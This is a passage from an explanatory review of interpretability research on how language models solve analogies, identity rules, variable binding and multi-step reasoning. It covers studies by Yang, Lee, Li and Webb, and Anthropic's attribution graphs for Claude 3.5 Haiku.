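Here the previous letter is the one before the star, ignoring the dots, so the answer is c. Another version used words instead of letters. The vectors grouped the prompts by known lists, such as the alphabet or the days of the week, or by whether the items were words or letters, and there was no common direction for "next".

Coming next in the alphabet and coming next in a row may be different relations that share a name. The formats also differ because the model has to recall Tuesday but can copy c from the prompt. This difference can't fully explain the result, because multiple-choice and open-ended antonyms differ in the same way and their concept vectors remained fairly similar. The search was also limited to linear representations.

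Llama-3.1 70B, the model in this experiment, also solved 99.2% of the successor problems. The results are compatible if the model has learned "next in the alphabet" as an operation on one particular list. Yang and colleagues' letter strings always used the ordinary alphabet, so such an operation would be enough to solve them. It would also help explain why other models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet. Opiełka and colleagues similarly link the missing representation to models' difficulty in generalising letter-string problems.

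### From one author to another

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied sentences such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which the model should complete with "George Orwell". The first pair is the only solved example. They tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they excluded analogies whose facts it didn't know and those it could complete without the first pair, since "1984 is to" alone might suggest Orwell. This left 500 correct and 500 incorrect cases per model.

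The first experiment blocked the last token from attending to particular positions, in one group of neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers did much more damage, so by those layers the position of "Jane Austen" probably holds what the model needs from the whole first pair. When the model answered wrongly, blocking "as" also often changed its answer.

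Lee and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to find out what these positions hold. They inserted the vector from each position into a new prompt designed to make the model describe it in words. One prompt listed pairs with their relations ("Japan is to Tokyo: capital of") and ended with "Persuasion is to" and the inserted vector. If the model wrote "author of", they counted the relation as present. The vectors usually held information about the person or book itself, whether or not the model had answered correctly, but they yielded the relation much less often when it had answered incorrectly.

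Part of this result may come from the new prompt, which already contains "Persuasion". A vector that only identified Jane Austen could therefore let the model work out the relation again. The difference between correct and incorrect cases is more informative than the presence of the relation, because the models knew all the individual facts in both.

The researchers then tried to repair wrong answers. They replaced the first pair with another that had the same relation and had worked in a different analogy. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the vector at the end of the first pair ("Jane Austen") to the word "as".

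| | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining errors corrected by the patch | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| All errors corrected | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models have trouble both extracting a relation and applying it, whereas people mainly have trouble extracting it. The patch suggests that a model can have useful information about the first pair without moving it to the right place. However, the percentages are probably too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the one that corrected the most errors. They also used only three relations ("author of", "composer of" and "official language of").

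### Matching one story with another

Lee and colleagues also used short stories. The model read a source story and chose between an analogous story that shared few of its words and a distractor that shared many of its nouns. It had to choose correctly whichever option came first.

In one analysis, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads to tell whether the source was paired with its analogue or with the distractor. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the classifiers averaged 82.9% accuracy. This doesn't show that the model represents the analogy, because a classifier could do well just by detecting nouns shared with the source, which the distractors contain and the analogues mostly don't.

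The other analysis avoids this problem. It compares the vector for every token in the source with the vector for every token in another story, and counts two tokens as a match if each is the other's most similar token:

alignment score = number of mutual matches / number of tokens in the shorter story

When the model answered correctly, the analogous story had the higher score in every layer, even though shared nouns should raise the distractor's score. The difference was largest in the middle layers. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model answered incorrectly, the distractor had the higher score in most layers.

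So the vectors for "house" and "lungs" seem to contain something about the parts they play in their stories, which is more like a role than a surface association. But the evidence is only that alignment correlates with correct answers. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether changing the alignment changes the model's choice.

### Analogy as a direction in space

Two studies from 2026 trained small models on artificial analogies to see what mechanism would develop. In the task that Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, designed, there are two groups of ten entities. Every ordered pair within a group has a relation, and the second group has exactly the same relations between its members as the first. Each entity therefore has a counterpart, much as the sun corresponds to the nucleus in the old comparison between the solar system and the atom.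 The model learns most of the relations, along with sequences of the form

entity, *f*, counterpart

where *f* is a special token for "the counterpart of". The researchers held out a tenth of these sequences for testing. With ten entities in each group, that is a single pair per training run.

A transformer with one layer and one head first memorised the training data, then learned to combine two relations, and only later found held-out counterparts. By then the vectors for the two groups had similar arrangements. The model could find a counterpart by adding the same vector to any entity:

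e_target ≈ e_source + f

Attention brings the source entity's vector to the position of *f*, where the residual stream adds it to the vector of *f*. As accuracy improved, attention from *f* to the entity increased, and the difference between the source and target vectors aligned more closely with the vector of *f*.

The mechanism developed only under some conditions. Each group has 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 possible relations as labels, almost every pair shares its label only with its counterpart in the other group. With 100 relations, many pairs within a group shared a label, and the model never learned the analogy. With 1,000, it sometimes learned the analogy and then lost it. It also failed when the experimenters held out 90% of the counterparts or applied very strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Wider models were not reliably better.

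To look for the same mechanism in pretrained models, Minegishi and colleagues described two small groups in a prompt for Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They measured the total squared distance between the vectors of counterparts, which they call Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of counterparts i and j. In later layers, this distance fell as the probability of the right answer rose, and the paper reports similar results for Llama models.

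That is suggestive, but a low total shows only that counterparts are near each other, not that they differ in a common direction. If every counterpart were one vector f away, each pair would still add ‖f‖² to the total, however well the groups lined up. The small model provides better evidence of addition because the researchers also measured direction there. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational and call for more targeted patching.

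### Analogy as resemblance

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied a looser kind of analogy in *Feature Resemblance*. If a chair and a sofa are both used for resting, and a sofa is furniture, then a chair is probably furniture too. The model learns the three premises during training and has to supply the conclusion afterwards.

Xu and colleagues prove for a simplified one-layer transformer that training can give similar entities nearly the same internal vector. Let V be the matrix that produces these vectors and W the later layer that reads them. If the vectors for chair and sofa are almost equal, then

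W V(chair) ≈ W V(sofa)

Whatever the later layer has learned about sofas then also applies to chairs. The proof assumes that the starting vectors are unrelated and that training adjusts one layer at a time.

The order of training makes a large difference. If the model learns what chairs and sofas have in common before it learns that a sofa is furniture, it concludes that a chair is furniture too. If it learns that a sofa is furniture before it has learned both shared properties, it can memorise every premise and still fail to reach that conclusion. In ordinary training of GPT-2 on artificial data, success was 100% when the model learned the premises together or the shared properties first, but 0.7% when it learned the last shared property at the end. The similarity between the entities' vectors was 0.995 with the premises together, 0.80 with the shared properties first, and 0.43 with the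 last shared property at the end.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned larger pretrained models on sentences such as those about the chair and the sofa:

| Model | All premises together | Similarity first | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The ordering agrees with the theory, but success is far from zero even in the last column. These models may have known that a chair is furniture before the experiment began. Llama had a lower success rate after joint training than after learning similarity first, yet its vectors were slightly more similar (0.82 versus 0.80). In Qwen-3-8B, comparing the full vectors didn't clearly separate the three conditions, so the researchers compared only the strongest 20% of MLP activations at certain tokens.

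Neither of these studies found variables with pointers. Minegishi and colleagues describe relational geometry, in which one vector stands for the same mapping whatever entity it applies to. This gives a kind of invariance, but adding the vector to an entity's representation already produces something close to the answer, so no pointer leads to content stored elsewhere. Xu and colleagues describe feature similarity, in which the model generalises because it represents two entities almost alike. Greater similarity makes it harder to keep the entities' differences apart. This mechanism also needs training on those entities, so it could not solve an ABA prompt whose random tokens have nothing in common.

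### Sameness, order, meaning and systems

The tasks ask a model to abstract different things, and they also differ in where the answer comes from.

| What the model must abstract | Example | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sameness | ABA and ABB | A token in the prompt |
| Order | Letter strings | A letter in the prompt, sometimes moved one step in a learned alphabet |
| Word meaning | Synonyms, antonyms, authors | Knowledge about a word in the prompt |
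| A system of relations | Analogous stories, two matching groups | A match that depends on several other matches |

Attention is unusually well suited to detecting that two tokens are the same, because a query can match a key whichever token they both encode. This may be why the clearest evidence that language models use variables comes from identity rules.

Reasoning about order requires tracking a position and applying an operation such as "next". The model may use some of the same heads to track positions such as "third item" in both identity rules and letter strings, which would explain their moderate overlap in the middle and late layers. The operation seems to be more specific to the type of sequence, since Opiełka and colleagues found no "next" that applied to both familiar lists and rows of symbols.

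For analogies based on word meaning, the model relies even more on what it has learned about particular items. Its concept vectors are fairly abstract, but they influence the answer less than vectors tied to a format do. These analogies share some middle heads with the other tasks, which bring information about the examples to the end of the prompt, but almost no early or late heads.

Representing a system of relations takes more than a variable like the A in ABA, which stands for a single item and has no parts. To match "house" with "lungs", a model has to take account of what each contains and what happens to it. The three-stage account doesn't explain how a model would combine several roles like these. The alignment of stories and the converging groups in Gemma-2 suggest that models represent something like this, but neither shows that the models use it to choose their answers.

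## What makes symbolic mechanisms form in training and switch on in a prompt?

Yang and colleagues studied models that had already been trained, so they could only guess why most of them have abstraction, symbolic induction and retrieval heads while the GPT-2 models mostly lack abstraction heads. Testing a possible cause requires changing it and retraining the model, which is far too expensive with 70 billion parameters. Li and Webb therefore trained small networks from scratch on a version of the ABA task and varied both the data and the architecture.

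Each of their prompts has one solved example and one unfinished one, without separators. With the tokens used earlier, two prompts would look like this:

```
ABA:  iac ilege iac    ks ixe      answer: ks
ABB:  iac ilege ilege  ks ixe      answer: ixe
```

The tokens were artificial ("tok13", "tok49"), and each prompt used four of them, drawn at random. The standard network had the same layout as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each.

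Patching the trained network pointed to three heads in the first layer that behave like symbol abstraction heads. They attend from the third token to the earlier token that matches it, and their outputs are similar for any two prompts with the same rule. So a network built like GPT-2 small can develop these heads, which GPT-2 models mostly lack. The difference is more likely due to training data than to size, although a network that does only this task can use all its capacity for it.

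### Swapping one role for another

Li and Webb measured how much a model relies on such a representation by replacing one role with the other and counting the changed answers. Let z be the residual stream at the third token, where the two rules first differ. For each layer, they averaged z over 1,000 prompts of each kind:

ê_A = average of z over ABA prompts

ê_B = average of z over ABB prompts

Both sets of prompts use the same tokens, so whatever belongs to particular tokens cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the third token's vector in every layer:

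z_new = z − ê_A + ê_B

In an ABB prompt they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives exactly the opposite rule's answer. For the ABA prompt above, that answer is "ixe" instead of "ks". The experimenters usually tested 400 prompts with new tokens.

A flip rate near 100% is stronger evidence than a mediation score because it measures how often the answer changes. The averaged vector can't carry "ixe". But as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, it could be a label for the rule rather than for a role.

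Lower flip rates are harder to interpret. The intervention changes only one position, so a network that compared the tokens at the end of the prompt would have a flip rate near zero even if it represented roles there. A network that the intervention merely disrupted might choose between the two unfinished items at random, which would give a flip rate of about 50%. The strength of the intervention is also uncertain, because the residual stream carries each addition into the next layer. Unless the experimenters corrected for this, the shifts in 12 layers may add up to much more than the natural difference between the rules.

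### How varied the data has to be

With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the flip rate was near 0% after training on 200 different prompts and reached 100% with 100,000 or more. But the networks trained on very little data had memorised it and failed on new prompts, so the result shows, unsurprisingly, that a network needs enough data to learn the task.

Vocabulary size is more informative, because networks with only 100 tokens did solve new prompts. When each network first reached 95% accuracy, Li and Webb measured a flip rate of 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more.

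Repetition may explain the sudden change between 100 and 500. A vocabulary of V tokens allows 2V(V − 1) different solved examples, and each network in this experiment trained on 2 million prompts:

| Vocabulary | Possible solved examples | Average appearances in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | Near 100% |
| 10,000 | About 200 million | 0.01 | Near 100% |

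With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a network could memorize which rule each of the 4,900 examples follows without comparing tokens, but with 10,000 tokens, almost every example in a new prompt is one it has never seen. This explanation is a conjecture based on the sizes of Li and Webb's datasets, since they describe the early solution only as based on first-order statistics.

Training on more rules had a similar effect. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% for networks trained on ABA and ABB and 95% for networks trained on ten rules. However, the ten rules were patterns of five items, such as ABABA and ABCCC, so the networks trained on them also saw longer examples. The 2 million prompts were also spread over more patterns. If all ten were equally common, each particular ABABA example appeared only about 20 times.

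### Accuracy without the mechanism

In the experiment on role-token bias, some tokens could fill only one role during training. At a bias of 100%, half the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B. The network could then learn which tokens were A and which were B, and identify the rule from the third token alone instead of checking which items match.

At every level of bias, the networks were almost always right on new prompts that followed these restrictions. The flip rate fell from 98% without bias to near 0% at full bias.

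The 98% is puzzling because the paper plots the course of this experiment for networks with 100 tokens, and in the vocabulary experiment an unbiased network with 100 tokens had a flip rate of only 5% when it reached 95% accuracy. The two figures would be consistent if the 98% was measured later in training or with a larger vocabulary.

To find out what the biased networks had learned, Li and Webb swapped the two halves of the vocabulary. Suppose that "iac" and "ks" had only ever been A, and "ilege" and "ixe" only ever B. A reversed ABA prompt would be:

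```
ilege iac ilege  ixe ks            answer: ixe
```

A network that has learned "ilege is a B, so the rule is ABB" will answer "ks". Networks with a 100-token vocabulary and full bias failed this test, although they were accurate on ordinary prompts. Networks with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias.

The failures are good evidence that a network can do the task well without the mechanism. Passing is less conclusive, because one shortcut still works after the reversal. A network could use a memorised list to identify "ilege" as belonging to the B half, then select whichever unfinished item belongs to the same half, which is "ixe", the right answer.

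### A mechanism that arrives late

When Li and Webb kept training the networks with 50 and 100 tokens long after they had solved the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. They compare this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later learns to generalise. But these networks already answered new prompts correctly, so training had changed how they reached the answer, which an accuracy test would have missed.

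The delay depended on the network's size. With 50 tokens, the standard network had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy converged, and the flip rate took about 6.5 times as many steps to catch up. A network with two layers, two heads per layer and half a million parameters took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was 96% as soon as its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that the small network had no room for the statistical solution. This fits the conjecture about memorised examples, since a list of 4,900 examples takes up more space than a comparison. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Harma, 2025) had also found that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

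It is less clear why the larger network changed its method. Li and Webb refer to a pressure towards compressed solutions. They trained without weight decay, so that pressure can't come from an explicit penalty on large weights.

### Networks without attention

Several features of a transformer look as if they were made for symbols, including the comparison of queries with keys and the use of separate values. Li and Webb removed such features one at a time, using 10,000 tokens, and measured the flip rate at the end of training:

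| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate MLP weights for each position | 100% |
| Same matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| Small MLP in place of the query-key product | About 90% |
| MLP with no attention at all | 100% |

The MLP without attention took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Like the transformer's, its flip rate fell as role-token bias increased. Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data drives symbolic mechanisms and that the architecture is not essential.

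For this task, the second half of that conclusion seems right. But the task was easy for an MLP because the solved example is always in the same place, whereas a language model may have to find a pattern anywhere in a long text. The intervention was also broader in the MLP. In the transformer it changed one position, but an MLP has no separate streams, so the experimenters changed its entire hidden state at every block. The 100% result shows that the MLP has a rule vector that works for new tokens. It doesn't show that the MLP builds the vector by comparing items, as an abstraction head does, and Li and Webb say that they don't know how it works.

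### Applying the rule by rotation

The small transformers developed no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. According to Li and Webb, early layers place both items of the unfinished line in the residual stream at the last position, each in its own subspace, or set of directions. The middle layers rotate these subspaces under ABA so that the output layer reads the first item, but ABB requires no rotation.

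Part of the evidence comes from classifiers that Li and Webb trained on the last position under one rule and tested under the other. All the prompts ended with the same two tokens, in either order. Under ABA, "ks" is the answer whenever it is the A, so a classifier trained to detect the answer might be detecting the token's role instead. Under ABB, "ks" is the answer only when it is the B, so testing under the other rule shows which one the classifier detects. In the first five layers, the classifiers always followed the token's role as A or B. They switched over in the next two layers, and in the last five they always followed the answer.

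This result has a simpler explanation than Li and Webb's view that early layers represent roles abstractly. The last position holds the second item itself, and with only two possible tokens, a classifier can identify A and B by recognising that token. The later layers are more informative because they show where the network has computed the answer. The evidence for the rotation is the path the vectors take through the layers. Intervening on the rotation itself would be a stronger test.

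Li and Webb suspect that the other two types of head need a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Another possible reason is that their prompts contain only one solved example, in a fixed position. Symbolic induction heads seem to search earlier lines for the same place in the pattern, and these prompts would give them little to search.

### Binding a name to an attribute

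Their second task comes closer to using a pointer. A prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should continue with "tall". The names and attributes were arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the network had to link them within the prompt. Li and Webb expected it to use binding IDs, the index vectors that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models.

They averaged the vector at the final name over prompts that asked about the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and swapped one average for the other. A flip now means the model gives the other name's attribute. Both a transformer and an MLP reached 100%, including for names left out of the averages. In the transformer, patching located two first-layer heads that carry information about which pair the question is about, and more heads in later layers that fetch the attribute. This mechanism resembles indirection much more than the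 rotation does. However, the pairs always occupied the same positions, so the "ID" could simply be "first pair" or "second pair".

The data mattered here as well, though the evidence is weaker. The flip rate was 23% with 5 tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. When each token could serve only as a name or only as an attribute, the rate fell to 44%, about what we would expect if the model chose between the two attributes at random. It is also unclear why this restriction should encourage a shortcut, since the fact that "Bob" is a name doesn't determine which attribute is Bob's.

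### What comes first in training

Three other studies tracked the order in which such abilities develop. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to look up variables in short programs. *In-Context Algebra* used algebra problems whose letters change meaning from one sequence to the next. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text.

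| Training data | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB with 50 or 100 tokens | Right answers, flip rate near zero | A role vector that controls the answer |
| Programs | A number from one of the first two lines | Variables followed from line to line |
| Algebra | Copied answers | Answers found by elimination |
| Ordinary text | Copying of common tokens | Copying of rarer tokens, less reliably |

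The programs consisted of 16 assignments and a question. A shortened one might be:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, three steps from z. For the first 800 training steps, Wu and colleagues' model learned little more than that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy then jumped from 12% to 56% because it had learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because the program generator favoured long chains, which tend to start near the top. A second sharp rise began after about 14,000 training steps, and by step 105,400 the model was right more than 99.9% of the time.

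To see how the finished model worked, they changed the 8 to another digit and patched activations from the altered program into the original run. The patch changed the answer at the "8" in early layers and, in successively later layers, at the "b" in the third line, the "q" in the fourth, and the question. The number therefore seems to move down the chain through a lookup of the variable mentioned in each line. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses a general operation. In four-step chains, the signal disappeared after the chain's second line, so that case is still unexplained.

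The model kept the shortcut it had learned early in training. When the answer was on the first line, it still sent the answer straight to the end of the prompt in an early layer, and it used the new mechanism only where this shortcut failed. Li and Webb's late-rising networks could also have kept their earlier solution. A high flip rate shows that the role vector can control the answer, but it doesn't rule this out.

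The algebra model had to predict products in small groups. A group is a set with an operation, like adding hours on a clock. Suppose that a clock has three hours, k, m and t, and that the prompt is:

```
mt=k, mk=m, mm=
```

Combining m with different elements must give different results. The first fact therefore rules out k and the second rules out m, so the answer is t. The solver doesn't need to know which hour m stands for. *In-Context Algebra* traced this kind of elimination to two sets of directions in the model. One raises the scores of all the group's letters, and the other lowers the scores of letters already used. The experimenters found these directions by training, as in distributed alignment search, but then checked on prompts that swapping them had the predicted effect.

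During training, the model first learned where the equals signs and commas go. It then learned which letters belong to the same group, then how to copy a fact it had already seen, and then how to eliminate answers. It learned to chain several facts together last, and even after training it solved only about 60% of the problems that required this. One attention head did most of the copying, and it usually promoted whatever letter it attended to, even when that letter was wrong. So the model became nearly perfect by learning several specialised procedures, some of them crude, rather than one general method for variables.

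### Common tokens first

All these models trained on a single artificial task. Niu and colleagues instead tested checkpoints from the ordinary pretraining of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the simplest test, the prompt contains a sequence of random tokens, some unrelated tokens, and then the same sequence with its last token missing. Ordinary induction heads can fill in the missing token, so this tests a simpler ability than the ABA task. All models with at least 410 million parameters completed at least 93% of these prompts correctly.

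In the 12-billion-parameter model, the ability appeared between steps 512 and 1,000 out of 143,000. No checkpoints exist between those two, so it may have developed more gradually than it seems. It appeared first for common tokens. Performance on rarer tokens had nearly caught up by step 4,000, but a gap remained at the end of training. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its position in the tokenizer's list, where common fragments tend to come first. In the largest model, the correlation between position and accuracy was −0.76, so the model tended to make more errors on rarer tokens.

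They conclude that the models do more than memorise but don't carry out a symbolic algorithm, because such an algorithm would work equally well on rare and common tokens. This is a fair criticism of the claim that models copy a pattern whatever its tokens are, but a weaker argument against the claim that they use variables. Models may represent rare tokens less distinctly because they see them less often, in which case even an exact procedure for matching tokens would sometimes miss a match.

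Another of their tests is closer to the ABA task. Each example lists four random words and then repeats the one in a certain position, and the model must do the same with four new ones. The largest model succeeded 78% of the time for the first position and 90% for the last, but only 22% and 30% for the two in between. If the model had a general pointer to "the nth item", the middle positions should not be so much harder. The first and last positions may be easier to mark, and every answer in the ABA and ABB task is the first or last item of a two-item line.

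Nobody in these studies tracked the three types of head through the pretraining of a large model. However, symbolic induction heads largely coincide with the heads that produce function vectors, and Niu and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that function-vector heads develop out of ordinary induction heads as pretraining continues. Symbolic induction heads might therefore begin by copying tokens and only later come to copy roles. That would fit the general order in the table above, and researchers could test it on the Pythia checkpoints.

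### Adding examples to the prompt

Once training has finished, only the prompt can change what the model does. Gemma 2-2B completes 17% of ABA prompts correctly with one solved example, 93% with four and 99% with ten. The extra examples might bring new heads into play or make the model switch to a different strategy. Wessel repeated Yang and colleagues' mediation analysis with different numbers of examples and found mostly the same heads with larger effects. These are the scores of the top head of each type in Gemma, which was the same head every time:

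| Solved examples | Abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 2.73 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 5.78 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 2.07 | 9.02 | 6.73 |

The paper calls this amplification, but part of the growth probably comes from how the effect is measured. With more examples, the model favours the right answer more strongly, which leaves more room for a patch to shift the logits. The one-example scores also come only from prompt pairs that the model completed correctly, so they don't describe the typical case.

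The other two models fit the description less well. In Qwen 3-4B, the score of the top symbolic induction head rose from 2.2 with one example to 3.5 with two, then fell to 1.7 with ten. Wessel notes that the effect seems to spread over more heads there. In Llama 3.1-8B, the abstraction head that scored highest with one example barely changed its score as examples were added, and another head overtook it.

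Wessel's patches from prompts with ten examples also test whether the heads already work when the model is failing. These are the shares of correct ABA answers when the patch covers every type of head that can take part:

| Model | No examples | Patched | One example | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 1% | 56% | 17% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.5% | 72% | 59.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0% | 44% | 27% | 95.5% |

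With no examples, abstraction heads have no third item to work on, so the patch covers only the other two types. The prompts in each pair shared their tokens, so retrieval heads may account for much of the gain. Patching retrieval heads alone raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 67% with one example. Wessel argues that the patch can't just insert the answer, because accuracy should then have reached the 99% that Gemma achieves with ten examples. But a partial patch could also insert the answer imperfectly. The earlier experiments, in which the prompts had no tokens in common, are better evidence that the symbolic induction heads carry a rule.

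The function vector that let Gemma complete ABA prompts without examples worked only within a range of strengths. Accuracy was about the same at 25 and 50 times the natural strength, but fell to 21.5% at 100 times.

Wessel concludes that the circuit is "present in the weights before any demonstrations". In one sense this has to be true, because examples in a prompt don't change the weights. But the patching experiments also showed that the later stages worked without any examples once a patch supplied their input.

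A mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference does. The conference site also has Wessel's abstract for *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, which has the same main results but uses "compositional" instead of "symbolic" in the title.

Wessel also tested letter strings in Gemma. The two heads that led the symbolic induction and retrieval stages were the same as for ABA and ABB, and their scores again grew with more examples, but the leading abstraction heads were different. Similarly, in Llama-3.1 70B, the early abstraction heads overlapped least across tasks.

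More examples may also make the representations that the circuit uses more distinct. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the model has to infer an unstated intermediate concept, such as the company that makes a product when the answer is the city where that company is headquartered. There too, more examples increased the circuit's effect on the answer, but they also made the model's representations of different concepts more distinct. If the same happens with identity rules, later examples both strengthen the signal from the first example and make it clearer which rule that signal represents.

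## What do circuit analyses show about reasoning in several steps?

Some questions have a middle step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model could do the same within one forward pass, or it could skip the middle step, for instance by recalling a similar sentence memorised in training.

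Yang and colleagues designed prompts to test a hypothesis about three types of attention head. Researchers at Anthropic wanted a method that could also find steps nobody had thought to look for. Their method produces an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the output for a single prompt. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that represents something a person can name, such as Texas.

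### How to build an attribution graph

Neurons in a model's MLP layers often respond to several unrelated things, so a graph of neurons would be hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers that computes nearly the same output through sparse features, meaning that only a few are active at once. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

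Each feature reads the residual stream x at one layer, l. The activities of the features in that layer are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

where the matrix Eₗ holds the directions that the features read. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A feature can contribute to the MLP output in its own layer and in every later one, so the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer l is

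ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ aₖ

The sum runs over all layers k up to l, and the matrix Dₖₗ holds what the features of layer k write into layer l. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real MLP output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The researchers then run the model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. In a test on an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of prompts, excluding those that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they add error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's estimates. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the normalisation that rescales vectors between layers, at their values in the original run. The altered model then gives exactly the same output as the original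 on that prompt, but only because of the error terms, so it might still reach that output in a different way.

With so much held fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each contribution from one feature to another is an edge in the graph. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

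w(s→t) = Σ dₛₗ · Jₗ eₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of the source, dₛₗ is what it writes at layer l, and eₜ is the direction the target reads. The matrix Jₗ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from the source to the target. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's.

### Three nodes and three edges

Suppose a graph contained only three features, with these invented numbers:

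| Edge | Activity of the source | Weight | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Texas → say "Austin" | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Dallas → say "Austin" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The "Texas" feature receives an input of 3 from "Dallas" and, if its threshold is below 3, has an activity of 3. The feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 6 through "Texas" and 1 directly from "Dallas", so six sevenths of its total input of 7 comes through "Texas".

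Real graphs can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues divide each edge by the total coming into its target, ignoring signs, and add up the strengths of all the paths from a node to the output. If the matrix N holds these shares, the total influence is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where N covers paths of one step, N² covers paths of two steps, and so on. In the small example, the influence of Dallas on "say Austin" is 1/7 + (1 × 6/7) = 1, because all of the input starts there. Pruning then removes nodes and edges with little influence. The usual settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

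The researchers label each remaining feature by reading examples of text that activate it, then group features that play the same role in the prompt. They group the features by hand because no automatic method worked well enough.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group's activity in the original model and see whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts. They often set the activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. In the example, setting "Texas" to −6, or −2 times its normal value, changes its edge to −12. The direct path still supplies 1, so the input to "say Austin" becomes −11 and the feature switches off. Setting "Texas" to 0 would leave an input of 1, which might keep the feature weakly active. Strong suppression can therefore show that a feature controls the answer, but not how much of the normal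 answer depends on it.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When prompted with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigns "Austin" a probability of 98%.

The simplified graph has six groups of features. Three represent words in the prompt ("capital", "state" and "Dallas"), one represents Texas, and two promote answers ("say a capital" and "say Austin"). The "capital" group includes features that also respond to words for a capital city in other languages. The "Dallas" group and, to a lesser extent, the "state" group activate the Texas group, while the "capital" group activates "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together promote Austin, partly through "say Austin" and partly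 by affecting the output directly.

The researchers suppressed each group at −2 times its normal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

- Without "Dallas", the Texas features switched off and the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%).
- Without "capital", the likeliest next word was "Texas" (66%). Suppressing "say a capital" also led to words that aren't capitals.
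- Without "Texas", the probability of "Austin" was no more than 6%.
- Without "state", "Austin" still had a probability of 91%.

We would expect this pattern if the model computed the place and the kind of answer separately, then combined them near the end.

A stricter test replaces the middle step. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed Texas and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places:

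| Features put in place of Texas | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

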